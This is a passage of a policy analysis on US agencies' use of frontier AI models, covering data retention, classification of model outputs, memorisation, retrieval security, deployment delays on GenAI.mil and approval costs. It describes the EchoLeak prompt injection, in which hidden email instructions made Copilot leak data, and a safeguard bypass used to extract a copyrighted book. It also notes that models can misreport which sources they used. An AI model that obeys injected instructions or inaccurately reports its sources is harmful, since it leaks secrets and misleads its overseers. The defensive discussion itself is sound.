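Both companies have since looked for a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Software searches them for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some customers can temporarily use the Fable models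 with zero retention.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends OpenAI a signal showing the category and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing it in August. OpenAI's staff could use the signal to decide whether to take action against the account, but could not read the prompts.

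Either system would suit an agency worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee, since the agency and the provider want to catch the same people. Both systems are weaker if the agency itself is misusing the model. Anthropic's warnings would then go to the organisation responsible. OpenAI would get an alert, but if it was about nuclear weapons, OpenAI could not tell whether it came from someone building one or from an analyst tracking another country's programme. A customer can clear up a false alarm by showing OpenAI the prompts, but the analyst could not do this if the prompts contained classified information.

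Microsoft warns Azure OpenAI customers that abuse detection "may be less accurate" when software reviews the content without a human.

On a classified network, an agency can keep full records of prompts and outputs without sending them to the provider, and it probably should. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores there. Deciding who inside the government may read the log is harder, because it combines questions from many secret projects. An agency could encrypt each project's records separately and give inspectors the keys only for the cases they are investigating.

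### How two harmless facts become Secret

The analyst's uploads include a newspaper report that a freighter docked at the port on 12 March, and an unclassified travel voucher from the analyst's own agency for two American cargo inspectors who flew to the same city on 11 March. Few people would be interested in either document on its own. When the analyst asks the model to list anything unusual around the date of each ship's arrival, its output includes the inference that American officials may have examined this freighter's cargo, because the inspectors arrived the day before it docked and left the day after.

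If that is true, the exporter could conclude that somebody told the Americans which ship to inspect, and start looking for the informant. An official could reasonably expect that to cause serious damage, which is the test for classifying information as Secret. Neither document reveals the connection by itself, so the pair also meets the executive order's rule for compilations.

A person could have noticed the same coincidence, but 300 documents contain 44,850 possible pairs, and few analysts would check them all. A model can search for such connections quickly and may report one that nobody asked for. Its guess may be wrong and so reveal much less, but an analyst on an unclassified network cannot check it against the Secret report.

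The analyst cannot formally classify the answer unless a classification guide already covers it. Under the executive order, the analyst must protect the information and send it to an official with the right authority, whose agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Meanwhile, copies may be in the provider's log, the saved conversation and the cache, all on machines approved only for unclassified data. Security staff would have to ask the provider to find and delete them, and the provider's staff might have to read the answer to find it.

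Zero retention would leave fewer copies to delete. If a new connection on the subject could be damaging, it is safer to combine the material on SIPRNet from the start, even when every input is unclassified. The hosted service would carry much less of this risk if the analyst only wanted the newspaper stories translated.

### Labels and nuclear weapons information

When a model on a classified network summarises marked documents, the summary needs the right labels. Suppose the search software supplies five Secret passages and one from a compartment that only 40 people may access, and the summary appears to use only the Secret ones. A cautious system would still give the summary the compartment's label, so most of the analyst's colleagues could not read it. A looser system might rely on the model's own report of which passages it used, but such reports are not always accurate.

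The analyst can settle some of these cases by checking each line against its source. The executive order also requires a writer who relies on several classified sources to list them. Secure retrieval systems that delete everything when a session ends could erase the information needed for that list, so the analyst would have to save that information with the answer.

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear weapons information. It protects Restricted Data, a category Congress created in 1946 that covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy. The category excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from it. Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is protected from the moment it is created, without an official's decision.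 If a scientist at Los Alamos asks o3 about a weapon design, the answer may therefore be Restricted Data as soon as the model generates it.

The government has argued that the act also covers private people who work from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had worked this out from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the act covers such work. A model on a provider's public servers could piece together similar information in minutes, which is one reason providers train their models to refuse requests for it.

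### Secrets that spread among cleared staff

A classified network keeps outsiders from seeing its material, but it also has internal barriers because most of its users don't need to see most of what it holds. Training a model on an agency's files can break down those barriers. According to German, a report that the Pentagon was discussing such training drew immediate criticism. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the problem "kind of a Catch-22" because a model trained on enough material to do its job "knows too much".

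Researchers have measured how likely models are to repeat their training text, mostly using published books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 50 tokens from a book and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. For 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, the chance was at least one half. That requires an average probability of about 98.6 per cent for each correct token, because 0.986^50 is about 0.5. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.13 per cent, probably because the training data contained far fewer copies of it and quotations from it.

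Safeguards on commercial models do not always prevent this. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and extracting about 96 per cent of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word. They extracted about 4 per cent from GPT-4.1.

Books are an imperfect stand-in for intelligence files, but the difference between the two novels suggests that an assessment officials have pasted into hundreds of briefings would be easier to extract than a report filed once. But engineers who retrain a model on a small collection often run through it several times, which repeats the rare reports too. A user must usually supply part of a text to get the rest, so extraction would be easier for a colleague who had seen one page than for an outsider.

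Retrieval avoids this because the secrets never enter the model's weights, but its protection depends on the access rules. If a clerk moves to another project and the search software still uses last month's permissions, the clerk can keep getting answers from the old project's files. An index that covers the whole agency also makes small mistakes worse, since a user can find a document without knowing it exists.

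An attacker can exploit retrieval even when permissions are set correctly. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker through a web address. The user did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

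An air gap would have blocked the last step, because Copilot could not have reached the attacker's server. But a dishonest employee inside the network could still use a document planted in a shared library to make the assistant copy secrets to a folder the employee can open. To prevent that, the assistant should be unable to write anywhere with weaker access rules than the files it has read.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

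On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for deciding which information to classify. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a small first deployment will begin within six months, using the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, the first rulings that a kind of information needs protection. Until now, specially designated officials have made those rulings.

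Hundreds of officials have that authority, and the Air Force complained in August that their old software leads to outdated guides, high error rates and too much classification. The department also has about 140 million pages of paper waiting for review. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thought automation could reduce mislabelling and help allies get information sooner, but warned that it might also make mistakes faster. If ACME mislabelled 1 per cent of the backlog, 1.4 million pages would be affected, and the harm would depend on how many of them it released by mistake.

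Wallin also pointed to an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary pieces together a secret from documents that the department declassified one at a time. Software that checks each page alone would approve both the newspaper story and the travel voucher. To catch the connection, ACME would need to compare every page with what is already public, and a language model could do that better than an overworked official. The department did not immediately answer questions about which models it will use.

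### The cryptography findings

The most sensitive outputs known from 2026 came from AI companies' own tests, not from government files. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, testing unreleased models on their own systems, separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

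*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) distinguishes these findings from the research Anthropic published on 30 November. Many readers confused the two. The published papers describe theoretical weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the basis of some new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The undisclosed findings affect some encryption already in use, but not the National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or explained how badly the findings weaken them.

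The government learned of this work months before the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. The companies, which also included Google to a lesser extent, had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared China might steal the research from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

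Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But the test logs may contain the same results, and anyone with access to the models might be able to reproduce them. The companies are therefore also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

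The law gives the government less control over these findings than over a nuclear weapon design. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Cryptography has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so a discovery that a company makes on its own computers is not automatically classified.

The NSA is considering rules that would fill part of this gap. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, an early-December Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the rules would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters' sources said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already paused such work at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements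 or who would enforce them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The joint statement was more sceptical of slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. That is a good reason not to rely on secrecy for long, but a short delay still helps if people use it to replace weak encryption. However, outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the problem is if they cannot see the findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure.

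The findings also matter for the prompts that agencies send over a network. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A foreign service that recorded the analyst's traffic this year might be able to read it in a few years if the connection used one of the weakened methods, even if the provider deleted its own copy within seconds. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, starting with the critical ones. Until then, an agency that uses a hosted service should find out which encryption protects its connection.

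## What isolation costs in time, tools and capability

An agency that keeps its model on a separate network has less reason to worry about intercepted traffic, but its staff may have to use an older model with fewer tools. Defense Secretary Hegseth considers this a military weakness. In a January 2026 memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Department of War, he wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and told its AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

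### How long models have taken to arrive

| Model | Starting date | Where officials got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Public release, March 2023 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, running by May 2024 but not yet accredited | 14 months |
| Claude 3 family | Public release, March 2024 | Palantir's platform for Secret work, November 2024 | 8 months |
| Claude 3 family | Public release, March 2024 | Unclassified cloud at Impact Levels 4 and 5, June 2025 | 15 months |
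| o3 | Public release, April 2025 | Classified network at Los Alamos, August 2025 | 4 months |
| Grok | Agreement with xAI, December 2025 | GenAI.mil, at Impact Level 5, 31 August 2026 | Nearly 9 months |
| ChatGPT | Announcement, 9 February 2026 | GenAI.mil, at Impact Level 5, 31 August 2026 | Nearly 7 months |

The last two rows count time from a deal because a product such as ChatGPT can run several models, and the department's launch announcement for the military version does not name any. Forecast International's figure for GPT-4 is longer than the table's, perhaps because it counts from when Microsoft began work, or up to when the agencies approved it.

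Some air-gapped systems got models early, which suggests that separation is not the main cause of delay. o3 reached a classified network in four months. Los Alamos already had a suitable computer, and OpenAI delivered the weights itself. Claude reached users with Secret data seven months before it was cleared for controlled unclassified work at Level 5.

The same thing probably happened again in 2026. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September that the Maven toolkit had moved from Claude to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven runs on classified networks, so some of its users probably had ChatGPT or Grok before colleagues could use either on the unclassified platform. Officials seem to move fastest where the need is most urgent, but these are only a few cases, and companies publicise quick deployments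 more than slow ones.

The table shows when models first arrived, but the delay before each later version matters more over time. Suppose a provider releases a new model every four months. If approval takes one month, officials have the newest model three-quarters of the time. If approval takes seven months, they never have the newest model and are usually two versions behind.

### GenAI.mil and the wait for ChatGPT

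GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Before then, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the platform passed a million users within two months and had 1.5 million by June. On 22 September, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

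Two days later, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That weekly figure is higher than the total Mazol gave for the platform since launch. Mazol was probably quoting an old number, because Kelley (2026) had reported nearly the same total on 2 July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

These totals do not show how much work people do with the platform. By May its 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That is about 44 each in five and a half months, or roughly two a week, although many joined partway through.

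Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled information began in February, and in June OpenAI expected it to go live in "early July", according to Kelley and Konkel (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*. It went live on 31 August, about eight weeks after that revised date.

A former defence official who had worked on such tests told Tucker that preparing a model for the platform was "arduous". Staff have to find computers for the model, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data it will use, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the separate environment where the model runs, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

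Approval is only part of this work. The department also has to find computers, which are in short supply across the industry. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told the conference where Mazol spoke, "We don't have the capacity. It's not just us; it's industry writ large." Customers of ordinary commercial APIs face the same shortage, although a large cloud company can move work between data centres.

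Commercial choices caused other gaps. The department had also planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, but the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms ended that plan, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Faster security testing would not have changed that. No public breakdown shows how much of ChatGPT's seven months went to testing, finding computers or anything else, so approval took at most seven months and may have taken much less.

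### What users cannot do

One official who uses GenAI.mil and also pays for Claude at home told Vincent that a job that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes on the home computer. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API access, could not be built into an email inbox and did not let users build agents, programs in which a model carries out several steps by itself.

This is an estimate by one anonymous official, who did not describe the tasks. The tasks were probably not identical, because nobody is allowed to take controlled information home and paste it into a personal account. Some of the difference may also come from Claude itself, which the department stopped using for reasons unrelated to isolation.

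The complaint about agents is only partly right. Kelly (2026) reports in *Gemini for Government* that in March Google added Agent Designer, which lets users build simple agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. Harper reports that users had created 100,000 agents by the spring. Google's examples are modest tasks, such as drafting a meeting summary or breaking a project into a checklist. The official may have meant agents that write and run code or act in other systems.

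| Function | On GenAI.mil | On an air-gapped network | Main reason for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web search | Available since launch | Impossible; staff have to import the pages | Isolation |
| Calling the model from other software | Not available in September 2026, according to the official | Possible for software on the same network | Policy and engineering |
| Email and files | Users can upload files, but the official had no inbox link | Possible if the email and files are on the same network | Policy and security |
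| Agents | Simple ones since March 2026 | Possible, but they can reach only that network | Policy for internal systems; isolation for outside ones |

Web search works at Level 5 because the platform has a guarded connection to the internet. Google Search was part of the original service, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). On SIPRNet, the analyst with the port report could not ask the model to look up that morning's shipping news. A programmer there would have a similar problem, because coding agents often download free software libraries as they work. The agency can keep its own copies of popular libraries, but someone has to update them.

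An API can run on an isolated network, where two programs exchange requests just as they would over the internet. Amazon already offers OpenAI's models at Level 5 in its government cloud, so that security level does not rule out an API. GenAI.mil's lack of an API is therefore a product decision, and perhaps a temporary one. The Department of War said that ChatGPT would start with chat, files, projects and reusable custom assistants, "with additional features sequenced over time".

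A better reason to be slow to give an assistant access to email is that it would also read messages from strangers. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant meant that one message could make it send out internal data. The department could reduce this danger by letting the assistant read email but not send anything, though that would make it less convenient.

### Attempts to speed up approval

Hegseth's memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum also called for faster reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the work. The AI office must report deployment speed to senior officials every month, but those reports are not public.

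DISA had to create an environment for a new product, so ChatGPT's long delay does not by itself show that the 30-day target failed. A fairer test would be how soon ChatGPT's military users got GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but there is no public date for that.

Civilian agencies have a separate effort called FedRAMP 20x. It requires companies to show results against a list of measures called Key Security Indicators, whereas the older process had them write long descriptions of their security controls. FedRAMP finalised the rules in June 2026, according to *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026). Of the programme's four classes, A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High.

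On 3 November, Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported these results:

| Class | Certifications |
|---|---|
| A | 7 |
| B | 12 from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government; none under the full rules |
| C | About 14 from the pilot, including ChatGPT; one under the full rules, for the AI search company Perplexity |
| D | None |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic. FedRAMP issued the first Class A certificate over 17 months after announcing 20x, but it spent most of that time designing and testing the programme, so the figure can't be used to estimate how long a company applying now will wait. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this.

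One company's experience suggests that approval can be quick. Presage Technologies, which makes software for measuring vital signs, finished the FedRAMP process in 62 days after teaming up with Knox Systems, according to *Presage, Knox Gain FedRAMP Authorization for Vital Sign Tech* (Jamison, 2026). It is unclear whether Presage used 20x, and one case does not show how long approval usually takes. FedRAMP 20x also does not cover classified information, so it would not get a model onto SIPRNet any sooner.

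### The price of separate machines

The cost of isolation is hard to estimate from public prices, because no provider publishes a price for running a model on a classified network. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini for Government. Both prices were promotional and cannot have covered the cost of the computers. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, but those ceilings are not broken down into classified and unclassified work.

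The main extra cost probably comes from idle machines. Suppose a headquarters needs ten servers on a normal day and fifty in a crisis. On a shared cloud, other customers can use the extra forty until the crisis comes. On an isolated network, the headquarters has to pay for all fifty all year, so each answer on a normal day costs about five times as much as if it paid only for the servers it used.

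The cost per person also depends on how many people share the computer. A supercomputer that costs $50 million a year would cost $100 for each of GenAI.mil's half a million heavy users, if it could serve them all. It would cost $5,000 each for 10,000 people on one secret network. A small network can run on a smaller computer, but it still needs enough processors to hold the whole model, along with guards, cleared technicians and its own testing.

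Stanley wants to save money by using models of "the right size and scope and shape" for each task. A small model can sort forms as well as a large one with far fewer processors. This would help most on isolated networks, where extra processors are hardest to borrow.

### What a slower update is worth

Some delay in receiving new models is useful. A team may have spent months adjusting its instructions until a model fills in a supply form correctly, and even a better model can then put the date in the wrong box. If the weights stay the same, the team can rely on its earlier checks.

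Testing takes longer when the dangerous mistakes are rarer. If a new model makes a certain serious error once in 1,000 tasks, testers have to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing the results would take 500 hours, or about a month for three people. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the same method would need about 300 people for a month. Hegseth's 30-day target is therefore reasonable for travel forms and staff papers, but much too short for work in which one rare error could kill somebody, unless software can check most of the answers.

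Hegseth accepted some of this risk openly. The memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that the department should tolerate some bad behaviour from a model to get it sooner. A slow process can also keep a faulty old model in use when the fix is a new version. Delay improves safety only if people use the time for testing, and not if the model spends two months waiting for a signature or a shipment of processors.

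Agencies can get stable behaviour without isolation, because providers often let API customers stay on a specific version of a model for months after newer ones appear. However, the provider decides when to retire that version, whereas an agency running the model on its own network makes that decision itself.

### One supplier or several

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever happened with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. Users also prefer different models. One defence official told Tucker that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and Michael said Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests asking Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for a first, second and third opinion,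 although models trained on similar text may share some mistakes.

Each supplier adds models to test and approve. Mazol said the department planned to put frontier models on SIPRNet, on JWICS and in special access programs, which are even more restricted. If three companies each release four major versions a year, and the department installs all of them on its unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, it has to approve 36 installations a year, or three a month. Because the weights are the same on every network, testers can examine each version's behaviour only once, which leaves twelve full evaluations a year and a shorter check of each installation.

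A second supplier is probably worth this effort, since the department needed more than six months to move most of its classified work away from Claude. A third adds less protection and could delay the other two if all three wait for the same testers. GenAI.mil had only Gemini for almost nine months, then gained Grok and ChatGPT on the same day.

Having several models also does little good if users cannot move their work between them. Hegseth's memorandum requires AI systems to have documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help. If Google left the platform, staff would still have ChatGPT and Grok, but they would probably have to rebuild by hand the agents they have built in Google's Agent Designer.
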